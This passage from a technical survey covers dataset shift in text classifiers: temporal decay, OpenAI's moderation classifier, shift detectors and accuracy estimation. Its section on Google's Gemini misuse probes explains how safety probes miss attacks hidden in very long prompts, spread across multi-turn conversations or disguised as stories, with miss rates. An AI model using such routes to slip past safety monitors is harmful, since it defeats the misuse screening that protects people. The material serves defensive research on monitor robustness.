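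The bottom row shows why studies of decay seem to contradict each other. The old sentiment classifier improved by 4 points over the years, which counts as no decay under the first question. But it was still 5 points worse than a newer classifier would have been, which counts as decay under the second. A developer who watches only the deployed system's score would see no reason to retrain it.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that DistilBERT lost 8 to 9 points of accuracy on two further tasks. In sorting *HuffPost* headlines into 11 sections, its accuracy was 79.4% on held-out headlines from the training years, up to 2015, and 70.4% on later ones. In sorting the titles of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. The two scores for each task come from different texts, but Yao and colleagues also trained classifiers on both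 periods together and concluded that the later texts were not intrinsically harder. Like Koh and colleagues, they included a dataset only if it showed a substantial drop.

They then tried a dozen alternatives to standard training, and none was consistently better. On headlines, the best reached 71.2% accuracy. On preprint titles, methods that trained on the years in chronological order reached about 50.4%, recovering 57% of the drop from the training-years score.

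### Why some tasks decay and others do not

How much a classifier's performance falls over time can differ widely between tasks on the same kind of text. Luu and colleagues report, for each task, the average number of points lost per step of time between training and test. On Twitter, the average is 7.72 for the party task and 0.96 for deciding whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation. On news articles, it is 5.46 for identifying the publisher and 0.98 for identifying how the article frames its subject. For Yelp ratings, it is 0.26.

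A plausible explanation is that the label depends on cues tied to current events in some tasks and on stable cues in others. Words of praise in a restaurant review meant much the same in 2013 as in 2019, and the vocabulary of the Yelp reviews barely changed. But criticism of the president would have pointed to a Republican in 2015 and to a Democrat in 2020. A score of 48.4 with two classes is no better than guessing, as one would expect if many cues had lost or reversed their meaning. These cues are relevant to the task but unstable, so an editor who judged features only by relevance would keep them.

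Yao and colleagues give an example from the preprint titles, where phrases about attacks on neural networks once indicated computer security and later became common in machine learning. A classifier that learned the old association makes more mistakes each year, even though its features correctly describe each paper's subject.

Label shift, a change in the class shares, cannot account for much of the loss on the party task. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. If the ratio went from exactly 2:1 to 1:2 and the classifier's error rate within each party stayed the same, macro F1 would fall most when every mistake in 2015 was a Democratic tweet classified as Republican. In that case, a 2015 macro F1 of 91.4 implies that the classifier misclassified about 21% of Democratic tweets. The same error rate with the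 2020 shares gives a macro F1 of about 85. The actual 2020 score was 48.4, so most of the fall must come from changes in what members of each party wrote.

The publisher task is a more direct check, because Luu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from each of the three publishers in every period. The class shares therefore stayed constant, yet the task had the second-highest rate of decay.

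For the sentiment task, it is harder to rule out a change in class shares as a cause. Agarwal and Nenkova report F1 for the negative class, which makes up about a fifth of the reviews, and the F1 of a single class rises when that class becomes more common. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of negative reviews and wrongly flags 7% of positive ones. If negative reviews grow from 20% to 25% of the total, its F1 rises from 71 to 73 even though its error rates on each class stay the same. Such a change could explain some of the 4-point improvement. The 5-point advantage of the retrained classifier is safer evidence because both classifiers were tested on the same reviews.

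Pretraining also affects how much a classifier's score falls. Agarwal and Nenkova repeated their tests with a network that started from random word vectors and so learned only from the labelled texts. On newspaper sections, its score fell 11.7 points, from 59.7 to 48.0, while RoBERTa's fell 6.0. On sentiment, its score fell 3.9 points, while RoBERTa's rose. Pretraining data includes many words that are missing from the labelled examples, so new vocabulary disrupts a pretrained model less.

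RoBERTa's pretraining text runs up to about 2019 and so overlaps with the whole test period, whereas a deployed model must classify texts written after its pretraining. Agarwal and Nenkova could partly check whether this overlap mattered by using GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, and ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Both were trained on text older than the reviews of 2016 to 2018, and the classifiers built on them did not do unusually badly on those reviews.

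Using more recent unlabelled text for pretraining did little to reduce the loss over time in tests by Luu and colleagues, which suggests that new vocabulary is not the main problem. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on tweets from 2020 before training it on the 2015 party labels. Its score on 2020 rose from 48.4 to 50.8, which recovers 8% of the loss measured against the classifier trained on 2020 labels. For scientific terms, continued pretraining on recent papers raised the score on the late period from 57.2 to 66.8, but papers from 1980 to 1999 raised it almost as much, to 66.4, so most of the gain came from the scientific subject matter rather than the date.

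### Classes that did not exist before

The temporal benchmarks exclude errors from new classes by design. Yao and colleagues kept only the headline sections that occur in every year, and the other studies also use a fixed set of classes. In service, new classes can appear, and a classifier that must choose from its original list mislabels every text that belongs to a new class. If 15% of incoming texts belong to new classes, accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however good the features are.

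Costache and colleagues group research on texts that fit none of a classifier's classes by what the developer knows in advance. If the developer has examples of irrelevant texts, they can serve as an extra "background" class. If the developer has only the names of the missing classes, a language model can judge whether a text fits each name. If the developer has neither, the classifier has to reject such texts itself, usually when its confidence falls below a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how many incoming texts belong to new classes, which is unknown. They also find that researchers have studied this problem far more for images than for text.

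### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures above come from models released between 2018 and 2020. *Hatevolution* (2025) notes that earlier hate speech research on changes over time had focused on BERT-based or older models. *HALTT* (November 2026) still cites studies from 2020 and 2022 to support its statement that hate speech classifiers degrade sharply with time.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports the steepest recent decline. Researchers trained BERT once to predict which Stack Exchange questions would attract high engagement, then tested it weekly for 52 weeks. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen popular question above a randomly chosen unpopular one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers turned to retraining every 13 weeks.

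ROC-AUC compares pairs of questions, one from each class, so it does not depend on the class shares, and label shift alone cannot explain the fall. The score fell below 0.5, which means the classifier's ranking had become slightly worse than random. Concept shift is probably part of the cause, because the label records how users behave, and the same question can attract more attention in one month than in another.

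*HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check whether a paper's references are genuine. Its main measure is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine references that a model flags as wrong. This rate rose by 35 to 62 percentage points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick when the test moved to papers from 2024 and 2025. It changed about a tenth as much for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data extend later into 2025.

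This is a demanding case because a model has little basis for recognising a reference to a paper it has never seen, whereas a sentiment classifier does not need such knowledge. The exact figures also depend on the prompt. Rewording it without changing the texts moved the false-positive rate on recent papers by 10 to 37 points.

Language models also get worse at predicting text the further it is from their training period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures this with the fixed-test design. Let L(s, t) be the prediction loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. The excess loss is L(s, t) − L(t, t), which adjusts for some years being harder for every model to predict. Excess loss grows with the distance between the years, and it grows faster when the test year is later than the training year than when it is earlier.

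These numbers do not translate directly into classification errors. Agarwal and Nenkova describe research by Röttger and Pierrehumbert in which large changes in how well a model predicted text came with only small changes in classification performance.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to detect hateful, sexual, violent and other unwanted text in the traffic to its models. OpenAI trained three versions on successively larger datasets and tested each on the same sample of production traffic. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added 60,000 labelled examples from production.

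Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the fraction of texts that belong to the category.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
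| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The final version was trained on more data as well as better-matched data, so not all of the improvement is due to removing the shift. The middle column suggests that the quantity of data mattered less than the match. For self-harm, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score by 0.023, and adding 60,000 production examples raised it by a further 0.535.

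Several kinds of shift occurred together. Production texts were much longer than the public ones, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, and many production texts contained worked examples written for a language model. The labelling definitions also differed. When OpenAI's classifier was compared with Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, each did better on texts labelled by its own rules. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.797 to Perspective's 0.691 on hate in OpenAI's public test set. Perspective scored 0.977 to 0.930 on toxic comments in Jigsaw's data, although OpenAI's categories match "toxic" only approximately.

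Spurious features caused some of the errors. An early version gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. It also tended to classify "all immigrants" as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. To find such cases, Markov and colleagues deleted words from training texts one at a time for as long as the classifier remained confident. This cut the average length from 722 characters to 16, and they estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. They dealt with the rest by changing the training data, not by editing the classifier's internal features. For example, they added synthetic sentences that apply the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket.

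Training on unlabelled production texts recovered part of the loss. Markov and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the hidden features toward similar distributions on public and production texts. With public labels only, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, which closed 39% of the gap to the score of the version trained with production labels. For hate, it closed 17% of the gap. Once the classifier had production labels, the penalty made little difference in most categories and slightly lowered the score for hate.

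Even OpenAI had trouble collecting enough examples to measure accuracy on rare categories. In a random sample of production traffic, 0.09% of texts concerned self-harm, so labellers would have to read about 111,000 texts to find 100 examples. Selecting texts that the current classifier scored as suspicious or uncertain raised the share to 1.85%, which would cut the reading to about 5,400 texts, but a sample chosen this way doesn't show how common self-harm is or how many cases the classifier misses. The production test set had about 5,500 texts. If they had been drawn at random, only about five would have concerned self-harm, so the scores for rare categories are either very noisy or based on a sample that contained a larger share of them than live traffic does.

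The figures are for a system that OpenAI has since replaced. By November 2024 its newest moderation model was omni-moderation-latest, which also accepts images, according to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024).

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured how probes perform when the incoming texts become longer. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and these were trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. By January 2026, Google had deployed misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

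The simplest probe gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores 5 and every ordinary token scores −1. A request of 200 tokens has an average of 5. If the user pastes it into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, which is about the length of the test prompts, the average falls to −0.999 and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

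| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest rolling average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
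| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens the ordinary ones still outweigh the relevant ones. Training on long prompts solved this but was 22 times as expensive. For further study, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that needs no long training prompts. It computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the surrounding text cannot lower a harmful passage's score. But a longer prompt has more stretches that could trigger a false alarm. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

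In multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful over several messages. All the probes in the table missed at least a quarter of these conversations even though the training data included such examples, so a missing type of text does not fully explain the loss. Switching off features of the averaging probe would not fix its failures on long prompts, because they come from how it combines the token scores.

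The miss rates do not depend on how common attacks are, so they can be compared across the test sets but do not show how often an alarm is correct. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would catch 97% of attacks and raise about 123 false alarms for each attack. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a full language model. In their tests, this made fewer errors than either classifier alone and sent only about 8% of prompts to the language model, which costs more to run.

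The researchers' test sets stand in for live traffic. Security experts curated and labelled the short attacks, and the researchers built the long prompts by combining requests with public code. The results show that length alone can disable a probe, but they don't measure how often Gemini users send such prompts.

### Shifts caused by the classifier itself

Some shifts happen because a classifier is in use. In spam, the standard example, senders learn which messages a filter blocks and rewrite them, as Agarwal and Nenkova note in contrasting spam with ordinary changes in language. A benchmark built from old messages cannot reproduce this, because their senders were not responding to the classifier under test.

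Kramár and colleagues imitated such an opponent by having a language model disguise each attack as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The probe missed 8.6% of plain short attacks. An opponent who kept adjusting the wording after each failure could presumably get more attacks past the probe.

A classifier can also change while the texts stay the same. Developers who use a moderation service usually block texts that score above a chosen cut-off. If they call the service by a name such as omni-moderation-latest, the provider can put a newer model behind that name. The same text may then receive a different score, and a cut-off that used to block 1% of comments may block more or fewer. This is not dataset shift, because P(x, y) has not changed, but the two can look alike from the outside. A developer can tell them apart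 by rescoring a fixed set of texts from time to time, since those scores will change only if the service has changed.

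## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy without new labels

A shift detector compares a batch of new texts with a batch of old ones and raises an alarm when they differ more than chance would explain. It needs no labels, so a developer can run it as soon as new texts arrive. An alarm is evidence that P(x) has changed, but the classifier may still be as accurate as before. Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled texts. Neither kind of method can detect a change in P(y | x) when P(x) stays the same.

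### The steps of a detector

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes how to detect shift by comparing a batch of new texts with a reference batch from the old source. The developer sets aside the reference batch, preferably from texts not used in training, because a classifier often gives more extreme scores to texts it was trained on. The developer then reduces each text in both batches to a short vector. This can be an embedding, such as the hidden features of the classifier or another language model, or the classifier's predicted probability for each class. A two-sample test compares the batches and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same source. The developer raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

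Black-box shift detection runs the test only on the classifier's predictions. Lipton and colleagues justified this for label shift by showing that if the confusion matrix is invertible, any change in the class proportions also changes the distribution of predictions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per text. Let F(z) be the share of a batch with a value of at most z. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two batches over all values of z:

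D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier has scored 100 old and 100 new reviews.

| Predicted probability of "positive" | Old reviews at or below | New reviews at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 18% | 17 points |
| 0.3 | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| 0.7 | 57% | 66% | 9 points |
| 0.9 | 66% | 88% | 22 points |

If no gap between these values is larger, D is 0.22 and the p-value is about 0.016, so the developer raises an alarm. The share of reviews classified as positive has risen only from 50% to 54%, which could easily be due to chance in batches of this size. The alarm comes from the drop in extreme scores, which a test on the predicted classes alone would miss.

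A vector of 30 hidden features requires 30 KS tests. At a level of 0.05 each, one or two would raise an alarm by chance even without a shift. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017. A p-value of 0.016 on one feature would then be too high to raise an alarm. With 200 reviews in each batch and the same gap, the p-value would be about 0.0001, which is below the corrected level.

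The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors at once, so it can also pick up changes in how features combine. It needs a measure of similarity between two texts, usually one that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The squared MMD is

(average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

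For example, averages of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55 give a result of 0.12. To get a p-value, the developer repeatedly shuffles the texts between the batches, recalculates the MMD each time, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original.

A third option is to train a domain classifier to tell old texts from new ones, using half of each batch for training and the other half for testing. If the batches come from the same source, the classifier can do no better than guessing. On 100 held-out texts, half of them new, 61 correct classifications are enough to raise an alarm at the 0.05 level. The classifier also ranks the new texts by how unlike the old ones they are, so a person can read the most unusual ones. The main drawback is that the developer must retrain it for every new batch.

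### Which detector finds the most shifts

Rabanser and colleagues compared these options on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and varied how many images they altered. The table gives the share of these shifts that each detector found.

| Vector and test | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
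|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities, KS for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, KS for each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained neural encoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not tested |

Testing the predicted probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts. This is convenient because a deployed classifier already produces them. With 100 images, however, even the best detector missed more than half of the shifts.

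The detector did worse on the label shifts. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some of the images of one digit or object, it found 7% of the shifts when given 100 images and 40% when given 1,000. Some of these shifts were tiny, since removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated several of these image tests with KS and MMD. Among shifts that affected only a small fraction of the images, adversarial changes (small alterations designed to mislead a classifier) were the hardest to detect.

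Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, point out that the power of tests on predicted probabilities depends on the quality of the classifier. For example, if the share of positive texts rises by 10 percentage points, the share classified as positive rises by 8 points when the classifier gets 10% of each class wrong, but by only 1 point when it gets 45% wrong.

The other weakness is the Bonferroni correction. With two classes, the two probabilities add up to 1, so both KS tests give the same result. Dividing the significance level by two then needlessly halves the false-alarm rate and makes real shifts harder to detect. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead compare random splits of the old data with each other 100 times and set the alarm level so that 5% of these comparisons would raise an alarm. On 21 tabular datasets, the most accurate detector overall used this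 method and combined tests on the predictions with tests on the input features.

### Tests on text

Drift detectors for text have been tested much less than those for images. *DetAIL* (2022), which describes a drift detector for text on IBM's Watson OpenScale, reports that a 2021 study applied KS, a kernel test and another detector designed for low-dimensional sensor data to document embeddings, and concluded that text needs its own detectors.

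Maia Polo and colleagues tested their framework on Amazon food reviews with five possible ratings. They split about 30,000 reviews into an old and a new source that differed only in the share of each rating. At the most uneven split, the shares ran from 12% to 28% across the five ratings in one source and from 28% to 12% in the other. Their method trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart and uses its probabilities to estimate the KL divergence between the sources. To get a p-value, it shuffles the source labels and repeats the calculation.

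Unless the split was nearly even, the framework correctly detected changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) and found none in P(x | y). The comparison methods missed the change in P(y | x). These results are good evidence that the framework can distinguish the kinds of shift, but only the test for P(x) works without labels from the new source. The experiment was also an easy case, because the researchers created a pure label shift by resampling, while real shifts are usually mixed.

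Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, compared 15,000 reference news articles about world affairs, business and technology with batches of 5,000 articles, some of which were about a new topic, sport. They converted the articles to vectors with TF-IDF (weighted word counts, here compressed to fewer dimensions), with Doc2Vec (a small neural network trained on the reference articles) and with BERT. The table gives p-values averaged over five batches.

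| Vectors | KS, no sport | KS, 10% sport | MMD, no sport | MMD, 10% sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

All the combinations detected the sports articles, but the columns without sport suggest a problem with TF-IDF and Doc2Vec. When nothing has changed, p-values should average about 0.5, or somewhat more after a Bonferroni correction. With TF-IDF, MMD detected a shift in batches that had not shifted, and with Doc2Vec the p-values were also suspiciously low. A plausible cause is that TF-IDF and Doc2Vec learned their vectors from the reference articles and so represented those articles differently from any new article. BERT does not have this problem because its vectors came from earlier pretraining. Building the vectors from one set of old texts and using another set as the reference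 batch should avoid it.

*ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a nearest-neighbour test on text embeddings and uses it to compare scientific abstracts written by people with those generated by GPT-4. Here too, the alarm threshold derived from theory did not reliably produce the intended false-alarm rate on real embeddings, so the paper also evaluates a version that sets the threshold by shuffling texts between the samples. Before relying on any detector, a developer should run it on pairs of batches from the old source and count the false alarms.

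### Monitoring a stream of texts

A deployed classifier receives texts continuously, and repeated testing produces false alarms even when each test is valid. If a developer tests a fresh batch every day at the 0.05 level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Sequential methods instead control the average time to a false alarm. They are also judged by their detection delay, the number of texts that arrive between the change and the alarm. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

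For label shift, Evans and G'Sell build the monitor from the classifier's own scores. They keep a running value R and update it after each text:

R_new = max(1, R_old) × (new frequency of the text / old frequency of the text)

In this procedure, called CUSUM, the developer raises an alarm when R passes a threshold. In the earlier spam example, the frequency ratio is 0.5 plus 2.5 times the probability of spam. A message with a spam probability of 0.9 multiplies R by 2.75, and one with a probability of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.55. The ratio averages 1 before the change and more than 1 afterwards. The new share isn't known in advance, so Evans and G'Sell average over a range of possible values. The method requires good probability estimates.

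In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a simpler monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. After each new prompt, the monitor runs a KS test on the most recent 100 or 200 scores. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and chose a value that only 3% of them exceeded. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, most of them harmful. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

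The delay depended on both the classifier and the type of prompt. For harmful requests rewritten in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, it averaged 32 prompts with a DeBERTa classifier and 94 with Llama Guard 3, a larger model from Meta. For attacks that add a string of machine-optimised characters to a request, Llama Guard had the shorter delay, 28 prompts compared with 37 for DeBERTa. When Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on traffic more varied than the controlled streams, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until he recalibrated it on representative prompts. If the reference batch is less varied than normal traffic, the monitor flags ordinary variation as a shift.

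Monitoring a single score can also miss changes that do not affect it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to measure as texts arrive. They describe it as a betting game. Before each text, the method picks a function f that should be higher after the change than before. The return r is the value of f for the new text minus its average over a calibration set of old texts. A running total M then follows the rule

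M_new = (1 + M_old) × (1 + λr)

where λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the average return is zero, so no betting strategy can expect to win. If the developer raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 texts, provided that the calibration set is large enough.

In one of their experiments, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Suppose f is 1 for reviews that mention it and 0 for the rest, and λ is 0.5. Each review that mentions ambience multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.24, and each other review multiplies it by 0.74. After the change, a stake of 1 would typically reach 1,000 in about 45 reviews. The method adds up bets started at different times, so it can be used without knowing when the change occurred.

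To choose f, Zhou and colleagues estimate when a change may have happened and train a classifier to separate the texts before that point from those after it. They tried this with embeddings, sparse autoencoder features, and yes/no questions proposed by a language model. On the restaurant reviews, detection was fastest with the questions. One question was whether a review mentions ambience, so the alarm came with an explanation. A fixed monitor aimed at ambience in advance was slow, probably because the researchers' sample sentences were a poor guide to where such reviews lie in the embedding space. False alarms were no more frequent than intended, even with only 30 calibration texts.

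A developer who trusts the label-shift assumption can also track the class shares directly. The usual method starts with an estimate of the new shares and adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match it, as described in the theory section. It then averages the adjusted probabilities over all texts to get the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. An online version updates the estimate slightly after each text. For example, with a step size of 0.01, an estimated spam share of 20% rises to 20.7% after a message whose adjusted probability of being spam is 0.9.

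Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, trace online estimation of this kind to 2021. They show that faster-adapting methods give noisier estimates. Their method adds a prior distribution over the class shares, intended for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. In tests on images, its estimates were up to 12% closer to the true shares than those of earlier methods, measured by KL divergence.

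### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, where confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the average is 0.85 on the new texts, the estimate is 85%. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning it is right on 85% of the texts to which it gives a confidence of 0.85. Neural classifiers are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number. This number is chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out texts from the old source, but the two may not match on the new source.

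Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not treat confidence as a probability. It has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled, held-out texts from the old source.
2. Find the cut-off for which the share of those texts with a higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate accuracy on the new source as the share of new texts with a confidence above the same cut-off.

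Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on the old source, and 80% of the old texts have a confidence above 0.75, which becomes the cut-off. If 68% of the new texts are above the cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 68%. Exaggerated confidence doesn't distort the estimate if the classifier exaggerates in the same way on both sources, because the cut-off rises too. Garg and colleagues also test a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities.

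They tested ATC with DistilBERT on the two text datasets from *WILDS*. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| How often two separately trained copies agree | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 1.6 | 7.1 |

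ATC was the most accurate method on both datasets, though its advantage on the reviews was small after temperature scaling of the classifier. An error of 1.6 points is small compared with the 7.8-point drop that Koh and colleagues found when they moved a classifier to clothing reviews, but it is nearly as large as the 2.0-point drop on pet supplies. On toxic comments, an error of 7 points would make it hard to tell an accuracy of 92% from one of 85%. In tests on images, the errors were larger still when the new source contained unfamiliar subtypes of the classes, reaching about 20 points in the worst case.

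High confidence on unfamiliar texts is the main danger for these methods. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a test of a machine-written text detector on 10,000 texts from ten domains that were absent from its training data. The detector gave one of the two classes a probability of at least 0.95 for 99.4% of the texts. People wrote half of the texts, and the detector labelled 60.4% of those as machine-written with near certainty. Its average confidence was therefore at least 94.7%, while its accuracy was at most 69.8%.

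The two-cue example from the theory section shows how this can happen to a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the old source. The classifier's confidence is 0.987 when the two cues agree and 0.826 when they disagree. After the spurious cue's accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, the cues agree on only 26% of texts. Average confidence drops from 95% to 87%, but accuracy drops from 95% to 10%. ATC estimates an accuracy of 84% if it breaks ties at random among texts with the same confidence. A developer might notice from either estimate that something had changed, but would badly underestimate the loss of accuracy.

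Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. In their example, the stable feature always identifies the class, though more clearly in some texts than in others. The classifier gives it some weight, and only the spurious feature's correlation with the label changes. The two features then conflict in every text below the cut-off, so the share of texts below the cut-off rises in proportion to the errors. The guarantee fails in the two-cue example because the core cue is wrong 20% of the time. Garg and colleagues also show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the stable feature becomes weaker in the new texts.

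*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such failures occur because existing methods take all their evidence from the classifier under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased on the new source. The paper adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. This should help when the second model makes different mistakes, but if both models rely on the same spurious feature, they can give the same wrong answer.

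### Finding the features that do the harm

Repairing a classifier requires knowing which of its features cause the new errors. The size of a feature's shift is a poor guide, because a feature may shift a lot but have little effect on the classifier's decisions, or its shift may reflect a real change, as when complaints become more common because a product has become worse.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, try to measure each feature's contribution to the loss without new labels. Their method pairs new examples with old ones so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. It then resets some features of each new example to the values in its paired old example and estimates how the classifier's error would change. The effect of resetting one feature can depend on which others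 have already been reset, so the method averages that effect over every possible order. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

Suppose the estimated error is 10% with neither of two features shifted, 22% with only the first shifted, 12% with only the second shifted, and 30% with both shifted. Shifting the first feature adds 12 points if the second hasn't shifted and 18 if it has, for an average of 15. Shifting the second adds 2 points if the first hasn't shifted and 8 if it has, for an average of 5. The two averages add up to the full rise of 20 points.

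Decker and colleagues tested the method on images, audio and tables. Pairing new examples with old ones makes most sense when the shift has altered otherwise similar examples, as when dirt on a lens blurs photographs. Reviews of a new kind of product have no such old counterparts. One can reset a text classifier's hidden features in the same way, but errors in the label-free estimate would carry over into any ranking of features based on it.

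Labels from both sources allow a more direct test. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies one to a BERT-based detector of toxic comments, comparing comments that mention women with all the others. It finds evidence that covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in some subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments (p = 0.00 to two decimal places). It finds no evidence that a change in P(y | x) caused such a loss (p = 0.83), though this does not rule one out. The more detailed tests, which identify the responsible variables, need inputs that people can interpret. BERT's 768 hidden features are not interpretable, so the paper suggests first converting the text into named concepts.

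### When the texts change but accuracy does not

Even a perfectly reliable detector would flag many shifts that need no repair. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear shift between photographs of objects taken from two different ranges of angles, but the classifier was equally accurate on both. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this did not reduce accuracy either.

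More data makes harmless alarms more common. At the 0.05 level, the KS test raises an alarm at a gap of about 19 percentage points with 100 texts in each batch, but at only 1.9 points with 10,000. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so a busy service can get extremely small p-values from trivial changes.

Monitors can also raise an alarm when a system improves. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system's draft clinical notes and doctors' corrections to them at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known update to the system. Their monitors detected the change. Among other differences, doctors had to restructure the notes or delete irrelevant material less often after the update, and many of the rheumatologists who used the system said the notes had improved.

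Detection benchmarks can hide this gap when their shifts are easy to notice. In Leong's experiment, harmful prompts replaced harmless ones, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm. One collection was supposed to contain harmful passages inside long, harmless texts, but the software cut each text after 1,000 characters, which removed the whole harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms on this collection, with average delays of 25 to 47 prompts. Leong therefore describes the experiment as a test for changes in scores, not for losses of accuracy.

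### What 200 labels add

A small random sample of labelled texts from the new source settles much of what unlabelled texts cannot. If a classifier is right on 160 of 200 such texts, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

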